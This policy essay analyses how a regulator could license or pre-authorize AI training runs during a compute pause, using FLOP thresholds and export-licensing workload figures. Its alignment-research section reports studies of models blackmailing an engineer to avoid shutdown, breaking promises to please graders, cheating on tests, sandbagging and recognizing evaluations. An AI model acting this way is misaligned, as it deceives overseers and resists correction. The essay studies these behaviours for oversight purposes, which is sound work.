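If one document in 1,000 is forbidden, a sample of 3,000 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding one, provided they recognize it. If only one in 100,000 is forbidden, they need to sample about 300,000 for the same chance. At that rate, the forbidden documents in the hospital group's data would still total about 21 million tokens if all documents were of similar length, enough for dozens of textbooks on making pathogens. Software could search all the text for known terms, but a determined developer could avoid those terms.

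Data generated by another AI model needs a separate condition. Training on it can amount to distillation, so even harmless-looking exercises may pass on some of a larger model's abilities. A class rule could ban such data or require the developer to name the model that produced it. The rule would still exclude biological sequences, as the specimen authorization does.

### The starting model

The starting point of a run is one of the easiest conditions to verify. A model trained from scratch begins with random parameters and no abilities. Inspectors can confirm that a run began this way if the developer declares the seed, the short number from which its software generated the parameters. If the run began from a known model, they can recognize it by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the published version.

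It also matters more than the run's own FLOP when the starting model is already capable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. A developer that starts with such a model needs to add only the last improvements. Cursor's results show how much such a developer can achieve. *Model Drop* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, against 59.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its default setting and 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest.

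The simplest safe rule would therefore limit general authorizations to training from scratch. That would exclude much useful work, since fine-tuning an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. Officials could relax the rule by publishing a list of older, weaker models that they had tested both before and after further training. They would need the test after training because they can't tell from a model's current abilities how much post-training would add.

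### Measured capability

Tests of the finished model come closest to measuring the danger itself, but the results arrive after the decision to start training. Tests can also miss dangers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject tests as the main trigger for a pause because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of.

Developers might also train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says auditors could detect this cheating by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs of deception. It also recommends keeping some test questions private.

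Test results can still help officials judge a run in advance if it repeats a published run with the same code, data and settings, because officials can test the model that the published run produced. Small numerical differences between chips would change the new model's parameters slightly, but probably not its abilities.

Tests can also show when to lower a FLOP limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a broad set of ability tests, so that officials don't have to guess which danger will appear first. Suppose language models trained with 10²² FLOP score 40 points when a pause begins, and a year later a model trained with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP gets the same score. The limit should then fall to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP or lower, since Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial margin for errors in the tests. Such tests would replace contested estimates of algorithmic progress with a direct measurement, but only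 of the improvements that developers had disclosed or inspectors had found.

### Six runs

No single feature passes all the tests, but a few combinations come close. A run looks suited to a general authorization if it starts from scratch with approved methods and data in a rigid format, stays under a size limit that officials review every year, and produces a model that can give only one kind of output, which is harmless. The tumor-outlining model described below meets those conditions.

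The other candidate is an exact repeat of the smallest of the three OLMo 2 runs. It would produce a general-purpose language model, which normally calls for individual review. But the code and data are public, officials can test the existing model, and anyone can already download it, so a repeat would add very little danger. A run that changed the data or method would not count as a repeat. The same reasoning applies to the largest OLMo 2 run, but the draft agreement would ban that run because of its size.

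The table applies the draft agreement's limits. The FLOP figures for the tumor-outlining and coding runs are invented.

| Run | FLOP | Suited to | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor-outlining model, trained from scratch on scans | 3 × 10²² | General authorization | Domain: the model can only mark scans |
| Exact repeat of pre-training for OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.64 × 10²³ | General authorization | Measured capability: officials can test the existing model |
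| Dutch hospital group's language model | 5 × 10²² | Individual review | Data type: text that could teach many other skills |
| Reinforcement learning to make Kimi K2.5 better at coding | 5 × 10²² | Individual review | Starting model: already highly capable |
| Post-training of OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 9 × 10²⁰ | Neither (exempt) | Total FLOP: below 10²² |
| Exact repeat of pre-training for OLMo 2 (32 billion parameters) | 1.16 × 10²⁴ | Neither (banned) | Total FLOP: above 10²⁴ |

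## Whether alignment and interpretability research can be pre-authorized

A tumor-outlining model fits a published class because it can only mark scans. Safety research has no such limit, but a regulator that held it up for months could prolong the pause. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to last until researchers solve critical alignment problems, which they say could take decades. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) lists progress in alignment and interpretability among the conditions that might justify raising the training limit.

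Training done for alignment research may also make a model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Companies would also have a reason to call ordinary development "safety research" if that label got it authorized. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing a pause, whatever the condition was meant to achieve.

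### What each kind of research trains

Much interpretability work involves almost no training. Researchers run an existing model and record its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They may then train a probe, a tiny program that detects one pattern in those numbers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic used to read the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was tracking how it would be graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

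Other researchers train auxiliary models to decode activations. A sparse autoencoder describes a set of activations, x, as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands or millions, then tries to rebuild x from them. In the version that Google DeepMind used, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly training favors using few features. People can often recognize what a single feature stands for. The finished autoencoder can't answer a question or write a program, because all it produces is a description of another model's activations.

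Researchers also deliberately train flaws into models to check whether a test can detect them. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120B, one to please its users, one its automated grader and one OpenAI's leaders. Their test for what a model tries to please gave the right answer in most comparisons, but did worse on the copy trained to please users.

Alignment post-training is the hardest kind of research to authorize as a class. It changes a frontier model that people may later use, and it relies on the methods developers use to improve a model's skills.

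### A draft rule

Article IV(4) of the draft agreement allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, which probably wouldn't cover most of this training. A fuller authorization could take its registration, record-keeping and inspection terms from the specimen for weather models, and add these:

1. This authorization covers training a tool that can only decode another model's activations, fine-tuning a model to give it a known flaw for study, and fine-tuning a model to change its conduct without improving its skills.
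2. The starting model must date from before the pause. For a flawed model, it must also be on the regulator's list of older, weaker models.
3. All the training in one project must total no more than 10²³ FLOP for decoding tools, or 3 × 10²² FLOP for fine-tuning.
4. Reinforcement learning requires an individual license.
5. The developer must run the regulator's ability tests before and after fine-tuning. If the scores rise by more than a set margin, it must stop and report the result.
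6. Flawed models must stay in the monitored data center.

Three published studies provide a realistic test of the rule. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) trained Claude models in ethical reasoning. Højmark and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning had changed OpenAI's o3. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so the estimates for Claude and o3 assume that each model uses 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters per token.

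| Study | One typical run | Whole study | Under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Authorized |
| Kutasov and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Not published | Fine-tuning authorized, reinforcement learning reviewed |
| Højmark and colleagues | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²² FLOP, without o3's own training | Fine-tuning authorized, any new o3-style run reviewed or banned |

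Every run in the table is well below 10²² FLOP, so the draft agreement would exempt them all if officials counted each run separately. The rule would affect these runs if officials added related ones together, or once the limit fell. At a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP, which could be necessary within two years, the largest autoencoders would need permission. Even now, the post-training rule that Miotti and colleagues propose would not exempt a small fine-tuning run if it added capabilities.

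### Autoencoders for Gemma

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 2,000 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a larger one. Producing it took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the training computation of Gemma 2 9B. That model has about 9 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, which gives a similar total for Gemma Scope of 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

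The whole project therefore used about six times 10²² FLOP, but no single autoencoder exceeded 10²². A typical one for Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 features and about 940 million parameters, and was trained on activations from 8 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, its training took 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The widest has about a million features and was trained on twice as many tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

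A rule must also specify whether generating the activations counts as training. *Group-SAE* (2024) gives the computation needed to train one autoencoder for each of a model's L layers as A + L × T, where A is the computation for generating the activations and T is the computation for training one autoencoder. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three times as much as training the typical autoencoder. Generating activations changes no parameters, so officials should treat it as inference. Otherwise, a student who trained one such autoencoder would appear to have used four times as much training computation as she did.

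Newer tools may exceed the compute threshold in a single training run. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extends the work to five Gemma 3 models and includes tools that read several layers at once, which take more computation. Training a hypothetical autoencoder with a million features to read all 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP for 16 billion tokens. The autoencoder could still only describe activations, so it would be a good candidate for general authorization even at that size.

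The remaining risk is that the findings help someone build a better model. Lieberum and colleagues hope that interpretability will help developers detect and fix hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, and Google DeepMind (2025) says the first Gemma Scope supported research on them. A model that hallucinates less is safer, but it is also more useful to a company trying to automate research. This route to greater capability is indirect, though, because someone would still have to train the better model, and that run would need its own permission if it were large enough.

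### Teaching a model to reason about ethics

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The model initially misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such tests. They fine-tuned it on 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens to about 1%.

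They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. At 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters, training on 3 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The text is about as long as 25 novels, so inspectors could read all of it.

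Reviewers would need to read the training data, because nothing in the code would show that this was alignment research. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time. A developer could use the same procedure to rewrite answers to programming problems and produce a better coding model. Both runs would meet conditions on the method, so the draft rule relies on checking the data and testing the model's abilities.

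Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AI systems, then checked that the improvement survived reinforcement learning. This check matters because alignment is worth little if later training erases it. But the draft rule would require individual review for it, because an official can't assume that reinforcement learning leaves a model's skills unchanged, even when a study includes it only for realism.

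### Versions from a single training run

The o3 study is the hardest to fit into a class. Højmark and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, even when its developer wants something else. What the model believes its grader rewards is usually also what the developer wants, so ordinary behavior can't answer this. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented memos, articles and other documents.

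They trained one copy on documents that described a grader rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leaders demanding honesty. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The measure was

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader favors completion − rate when the grader favors honesty

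A version of o3 from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 points. For an early version the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The researchers also taught four versions opposing preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Sensitivity to the grader generally rose through the run, clearly on two of their four main coding tests but with mixed results on the other two. All the versions came from a run without safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

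The coding-style experiments used 36 fine-tunes of each version, or 144 in total, each on about 20 million tokens. Together, the fine-tunes come to between 2 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²² FLOP, which a class rule could allow. But the study was possible only because OpenAI had done a large reinforcement-learning run to make o3 more capable and saved versions along the way. A pause is meant to stop runs like that. If the rule authorized them whenever somebody planned to study the results, any developer could qualify by saving a few versions.

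Researchers could learn a good deal from past training runs. A pause law could require developers to keep their existing checkpoints and let vetted researchers fine-tune them in a monitored data center. Access to these checkpoints wouldn't help anyone study methods invented later, or test whether a new form of reinforcement learning avoids the problem. Those studies would need new runs, and officials would have to review each one individually.

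The same paper contains a smaller version of this difficulty. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that outside researchers had trained through reinforcement learning to cheat on tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120B, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other was based on Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. An inspector who checked only the starting model and training method would have trouble distinguishing that training run from a commercial run to make Kimi K2.5 better at coding.

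### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) gave an early reason not to authorize every run that improves a model's score on a safety benchmark. It compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability and training computation. A developer can show "safety progress" on such a benchmark by training a larger model.

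Suppose every 10-point rise in capability across existing models comes with an 8-point rise on a safety benchmark. A run that adds 5 points of capability and 4 of safety has done no more for safety than ordinary scaling would. A regulator should look for improvement beyond what capability predicts, which *Safetywashing* calls differential progress. Condition 5 of the draft rule partly tests for this by measuring ability separately. However, a benchmark that correlates weakly with capability may still measure nothing useful.

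The 2026 studies show that safety and capability can also move in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities also made the model more willing to break a promise for a grader. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, however, alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. They also found that training directly on scenarios like those in a test can improve the test score without reducing misbehavior elsewhere. A regulator therefore can't infer a training run's effect on capability from the model's safety score, and sometimes can't even infer its effect on safety.

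### Requiring publication

Under some proposals, no one would have to decide what counts as safety research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25%, on "transparent" safety work. About 70% would go to serving outside customers. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from the 25%, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that used its quota to find a better training method would have to share it with competitors, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse.

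Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers some support for reserving a share. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case, and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in the model "unless safety work also advances capability", which is the problem that publication is meant to control.

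Requiring publication would only partly prevent misuse of a safety quota. Developers that already publish their models, as several leading Chinese companies do, would lose little by revealing trade secrets. A quota set as a share of a company's compute also doesn't limit the size of a training run. A company with a million H100-equivalents could put 250,000 of them into its safety quota, and at 40% of peak speed they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. During a pause, a publication rule would therefore have to be combined with a cap on training compute.

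Some results are also dangerous to publish. Instructions for making a model cheat would help people who want such a model, and a better training method would help any developer hiding from inspectors. Requiring developers to publish that method would work against the draft agreement's restrictions on algorithm research.

Publishing a test can also make it unreliable for models trained later. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that the blackmail scenario wasn't in their two models' pre-training data, because Anthropic published the scenario after it had pre-trained them. The training data of later models may include descriptions of it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test of this kind and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

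A regulator could reduce these dangers by accepting confidential deposits of sensitive code and results, then releasing them when it was safe. Officials would still have to judge which results were sensitive. That is easier than judging why a company did the work, since they can look at the results and consider what a stranger could do with them. But the more a company could withhold, the less publication would deter it from using the quota for capability research.

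### Purpose tests and size caps

By November, members of the AI Futures Project had returned to classifying work by what it contributes to. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips and classify it as capabilities or non-capabilities work. Anything that helps capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. About every two weeks, a company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. An outside auditor would verify the report.

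If a company had mislabeled 10% of its non-capabilities computation, 30 random picks would include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time. At 1%, the chance would be only 26%, but it would rise quickly over successive reports. Someone would still have to recognize the project as mislabeled, and Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the ways to attack their scheme. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. They also concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

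Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept fuzzy boundaries and prefer to err toward calling work "capabilities". They would exclude "narrow safety activities" from that category, but would drop the exclusion if it proved too hard to apply. This caution makes sense when a company can count doubtful cases against a capabilities budget. In a licensing system, those cases would go to individual review, and they could include much of the research that a pause is meant to make time for. Dean and Larsen's definition, read strictly, could cover even an autoencoder project that helps developers fix hallucinations.

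Inspectors can check a size cap without judging a run's purpose. Most of the studies described here would also fit under one, because their individual runs were small. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computation as negligible. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the 3 million tokens of ethical advice changed Claude's conduct as much as a data set 28 times larger. They didn't measure skill, but a small, well-chosen set of programming examples might also improve skill as much as a far larger set. A cap low enough to rule that out would also stop the alignment work.

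The cap could be the main safeguard for decoding tools, because their outputs are harmless at any size researchers are likely to want. Fine-tuning needs both the cap and the ability tests, and publication or a confidential deposit would give outsiders a chance to notice what the tests missed. Reviewers would then have to judge purpose mainly for new reinforcement-learning runs, where they could ask why saved checkpoints wouldn't do, how small the run could be, and who would control the model afterward.

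## How many applications to expect and what a regulator can process

Reviewing new reinforcement-learning runs individually helps only if reviewers have time to study them. No government has licensed training runs, so the closest evidence on workload comes from export licensing, where official figures conflict with exporters' accounts.

### How long American exporters wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. They took an average of 62 days each, up from 60 in 2024. BIS points out that this beat the 90-day benchmark despite a 43-day government shutdown. But Transport Topics reports that in fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of only 38 days each.

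Exporters report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026. In its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents gave average review times above 180 days, including 33% who gave averages of at least 300 days. Only 22% gave averages within the 90-day limit. The survey received only 31 substantive responses. Almost all came from large companies, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and CSIS reached them through trade associations that want faster licensing.

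The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, also got 31 responses to a survey in July. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66% of the companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. These are shares of companies, not of applications, so a company with 50 applications counts toward the 66% even if only one has been pending that long.

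The sources conflict partly because they cover different exports. BIS's average includes exports as varied as firearms and fracking equipment, while the surveys lean toward advanced technology and China. If one application in ten took 240 days and the rest averaged 42, the overall average would still be about 62 days.

The official average also leaves out every application that BIS hasn't yet decided. When a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, the number of pending cases is

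pending = applications per day × average days to a decision

For BIS in 2025, that gives 30,500 / 365 × 62, or about 5,200 applications pending at any time. The estimate is too low if some applications sit untouched, because the 62-day average includes only decided applications. If BIS had also been holding 1,000 applications for a year, deciding them all in 2025, on top of the 30,500, would have raised the average to about 72 days and made its record look worse.

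Some applications do seem to have stalled at BIS. Several respondents told CSIS that applications for exports to certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage while BIS's leaders settled their policy. Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though there were only seven others. The wait may also be longer because applications to export to China are harder to judge.

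The number of pending cases may have grown too. Anonymous sources told Transport Topics that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025 than in 2024, while applications fell by 15%. If in 2024 BIS finished as many applications as it received, then in 2025 it received about 34,600 and finished about 30,500, adding roughly 4,000 to the queue. The source who gave the 15% figure denied that tighter political control had caused a backlog.

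BIS's average wait times probably hide stalled cases, but outsiders can't tell how many. BIS could settle the question by publishing how many applications it received and how many it finished, which the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee asked for in July. A pause regulator should therefore publish the number and age of its pending applications, not just the average wait for finished ones.

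### Staff losses

BIS had 101 fewer employees by spring 2026 than in 2024, a drop of 19%. Transport Topics also found that Export Administration, the unit that handles applications, had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with the bureau said many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

New money has gone mostly to catching violators. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, the administration asked for 226 new positions in enforcement and 19 in Export Administration, and even those 19 were mainly to support enforcement. Meanwhile, the bureau's November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), will add to the licensing work.

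Before the departures, Export Administration had the equivalent of 216 full-time staff. If each worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing but review applications, they could spend about 11 hours on each of 30,500 applications. The unit actually spends less time per application because it also investigates imports and surveys defense suppliers, but reviewers in other departments add to the total.

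### British applications and registrations

Britain received 14,849 applications for standard individual licences in 2025 and 1,192 registrations for OGELs, one type of general authorization, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) gives 1,590 OGEL registrations for the same year. The higher figure probably includes other types of general licence, since the annual report's registrations for all types total 1,589.

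Neither figure measures how much trade relies on general authorizations, because an exporter can make many shipments after registering once, and the government doesn't yet publish data on how exporters use their licences. They do show the difference in workload, because officials had to judge each of the 14,849 applications but generally not the registrations.

The median individual application took 19 or 20 working days, depending on which of two computer systems handled it. The government aims to finish 70% of applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60, but it missed both targets. On the newer system, which handled most applications, it finished 53% within 20 days and 91% within 60. That system also restarts the clock whenever an exporter amends an application, so exporters may wait longer than the recorded times. The government has met the 60-day target only twice since introducing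 it in 2013. It attributes the recent delays to complex cases and the change of software, since the number of applications has stayed fairly steady.

Of 15,010 decisions on standard individual licences, 2,865 were that the exporter didn't need one, while only 501 were refusals. A pause regulator should expect many unnecessary applications too, because a cautious developer whose run came close to the threshold would probably apply anyway.

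### How many training runs would need permission

For AI, the best starting point is the number of models that developers have already trained. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 above 10²³. That is about a fourfold rise from 75, the midpoint of Scher and colleagues' range. Any count at 10²² would miss many models because smaller ones attract less attention, but another fourfold rise would give about 1,300.

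If the total number of models doubles every year, each year's new models equal all the earlier ones combined. A regulator could then expect twice the mid-2025 totals in new models during the 12 months from mid-2026.

Annual doubling is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, which is close to doubling every year. Its scenarios for 2030 range from about 60 models in the conservative case to more than 500 in the aggressive one. Growth was once faster at 10²³ FLOP, where Epoch AI found two models in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. The supply of chips also leaves room for growth. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

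Counts of released models leave out most training runs. Epoch AI can count only publicly known models, and it treats DeepSeek-R1 and its base model as one. Developers also do trial runs, restart failed runs and test methods they later drop. A regulator that licensed runs individually would have to review all of these that were large enough to need a license.

Trial runs are usually much smaller than the final run, so the correction for them should grow as the threshold falls. The multipliers in the table are guesses, rising from two runs per released model at 10²⁵ FLOP to 30 at 10²². Each row covers the whole world and includes all larger runs.

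| Threshold | New released models a year | Runs per released model | Applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 650 | 10 | 6,500 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2,600 | 30 | 78,000 |

Developers have enough chips for the number of runs in the last figure. About 71,500 of them would be between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. If these runs averaged 3 × 10²² FLOP, they would occupy about 170,000 H100s for a year. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single company with national status buy nearly twice that many over two years.

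The number of applications at 10²² FLOP depends heavily on how many runs are assumed per released model. Three runs instead of 30 would mean 7,800 applications, and 100 runs would mean 260,000. A government could measure this number instead of guessing by having monitored data centers count their runs for a few months before licensing began.

### From applications to reviewers

Suppose a reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on applications. A light review might take 40 hours, enough to check the FLOP estimate, compare the code with a list of approved techniques, and sample the data. A full review might take 400 hours, enough to also study an unfamiliar method, question the developer, and test checkpoints during training. Both review times are assumptions. Even the light review would take more than three times the 11 hours that Export Administration could have spent on an average application.

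| Threshold | Reviewer-years, light review | Reviewer-years, full review | Pending applications if decisions take 62 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 | 35 | 24 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 | 150 | 100 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 160 | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |

On these assumptions, officials could fully review every run above 10²⁴ FLOP with 150 reviewers, or nearly 190 if each kept a fifth of the year free for surges in applications. Both numbers are smaller than Export Administration's staff before the departures. If the threshold were 10²³ FLOP, an agency of that size could manage only light reviews. At 10²² FLOP, even light reviews would take about nine times as many people.

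Universal review therefore suits the band proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, but not the band in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which starts at 10²². The draft agreement's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would remove only about 600 of the 78,000 applications. Having both American and Chinese inspectors approve each run could double the work.

If algorithms improve by a factor of ten a year, which is the best estimate, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in two years. The regulator would then need 20,000 reviewers for full reviews instead of 150, even if the number of runs of each size stayed the same. If algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10²³ FLOP in two years, and the regulator would need roughly 1,600 reviewers.

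Delays are also a greater burden for small runs. For an 18-day run on 16 H100s, a 62-day wait for permission would last more than three times as long as the training, and a 180-day wait would last ten times as long.

Officials could reduce the number of applications by licensing projects instead of runs. Britain issues open individual licences, which let a named exporter make multiple shipments of specified goods. It received 444 applications for them in 2025. If one license covered a model and all its trial runs, a threshold of 10²² FLOP would produce 2,600 applications a year. Reviewing them all would take 65 reviewer-years with light reviews or 650 with full reviews. But officials would be approving a plan before the developer knew which experiments it would want to run. To keep much of the value of individual review, they would have to require a new application whenever the developer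 significantly changed its method.

### Whether a pause would reduce demand

These estimates extend a trend from years without a pause, and Epoch AI notes that its forecast doesn't account for the effect of regulation. A pause might well reduce the number of applications. Developers do many small runs to prepare for large ones, and they would have no reason to do those if the large runs were illegal. A list of approved techniques would also rule out many experiments with new methods.

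However, a ban on large runs would leave many chips idle. Some owners would use them to serve customers with existing models, but others might train more models just below the limit. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about 1,260 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or 126,000 runs of 10²². One company could then submit more applications than the table's forecast for the whole world.

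Even if applications fell by 90%, full review would be impractical at 10²² FLOP, where it would still take about 2,000 reviewer-years. Light reviews at that threshold would take about 200, which a regulator the size of Export Administration could just manage. The fall would matter most at 10²³ FLOP, where full reviews would take only about 160 reviewer-years. But a regulator shouldn't plan on such a fall before seeing it. Lower demand also doesn't guarantee faster decisions, since American exporters submitted fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024 and still waited slightly longer on average.

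### Paying for reviewers with fees

Applicants could pay for the staff. Suppose a reviewer costs $300,000 a year, including salary, office and computing. A light review would then cost $7,500 and a full review $75,000. The table compares these fees with the computing cost of a training run exactly at each threshold, at $3 per H100-hour.

| Size of run | Cost of computing | Light-review fee as a share | Full-review fee as a share |
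|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $21 million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10²³ FLOP | $210,000 | 4% | 36% |
| 10²² FLOP | $21,000 | 36% | 360% |

Fees could easily pay for full reviews of runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but for the smallest runs, the fee would be more than three times the cost of the computing. Taxpayers could cover the difference, but 20,000 reviewers would cost about $6 billion a year, roughly 20 times what the administration requested for all of BIS in 2026. The regulator should publish a flat fee so that officials can't bargain over it.

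Even a well-funded AI regulator would have trouble finding qualified reviewers. Respondents complained to CSIS that BIS lacked staff with enough technical expertise in semiconductors. An AI regulator would have to compete with AI companies for a small group of specialists, and new reviewers would need time to learn the work.

Extra reviewers also don't help when applications wait for one person's signature. Transport Topics reports that Kessler, at BIS, tells companies with delayed applications to call him. If the head of an AI regulator spent 10 minutes on each decision, 600 applications a year would take less than half an hour per working day, 6,500 would take more than four hours, and 78,000 would take 52 hours. A regulator with a low threshold would have to let ordinary reviewers make final decisions in all but the hardest cases.

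### Using AI to review applications

AI could do much of the routine work, such as recalculating the FLOP, comparing code with the approved list and searching far more training data than people could read. If it cut the human work in a full review by 90%, each would take 40 hours of a person's time. Full reviews of every run above 10²³ FLOP would then need about 160 people, but full reviews of every run above 10²² would still need about 2,000.

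Export licensing offers little evidence that savings of that size are realistic. The UK government reports that one of its advisory teams is piloting an automated tool to sort cases and that officials now assess some complex applications in batches of similar cases. It hasn't published figures on how much time either change saves.

An AI reviewer would also bring new risks. The best systems come from companies that would be applying for licenses, so a regulator might depend on a company's model to judge that company's runs. A flaw in the reviewer could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed, and a developer that found the flaw could tailor its code and data to exploit it. Developers would also use AI to draft applications and run more experiments, which would add to the regulator's work.

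AI would help a regulator most in checking applications against fixed conditions, such as the size of the run and the list of techniques. But if officials trusted software to do this, they could publish the conditions as a general authorization and run the same software when a developer gave notice. The developer would not have to wait for a license, and human reviewers could focus on runs that failed the checks or used methods the software didn't recognize.

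## How often permit holders misclassify their own activity

A developer decides that its training run fits the authorized class before a person or program checks its notice. Nobody has yet had to make that judgment about AI training. British exporters make a similar one whenever they use an open general export licence (OGEL), and government inspectors regularly find mistakes.

### What British inspectors find

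The Export Control Joint Unit inspects companies and individuals that hold open general or open individual licences. It also inspects brokers, and exporters that send items electronically under standard individual licences. It aims to contact new licence holders after they register, to repeat routine checks at intervals that depend on risk, and to revisit a site six to eight months after it fails an inspection.

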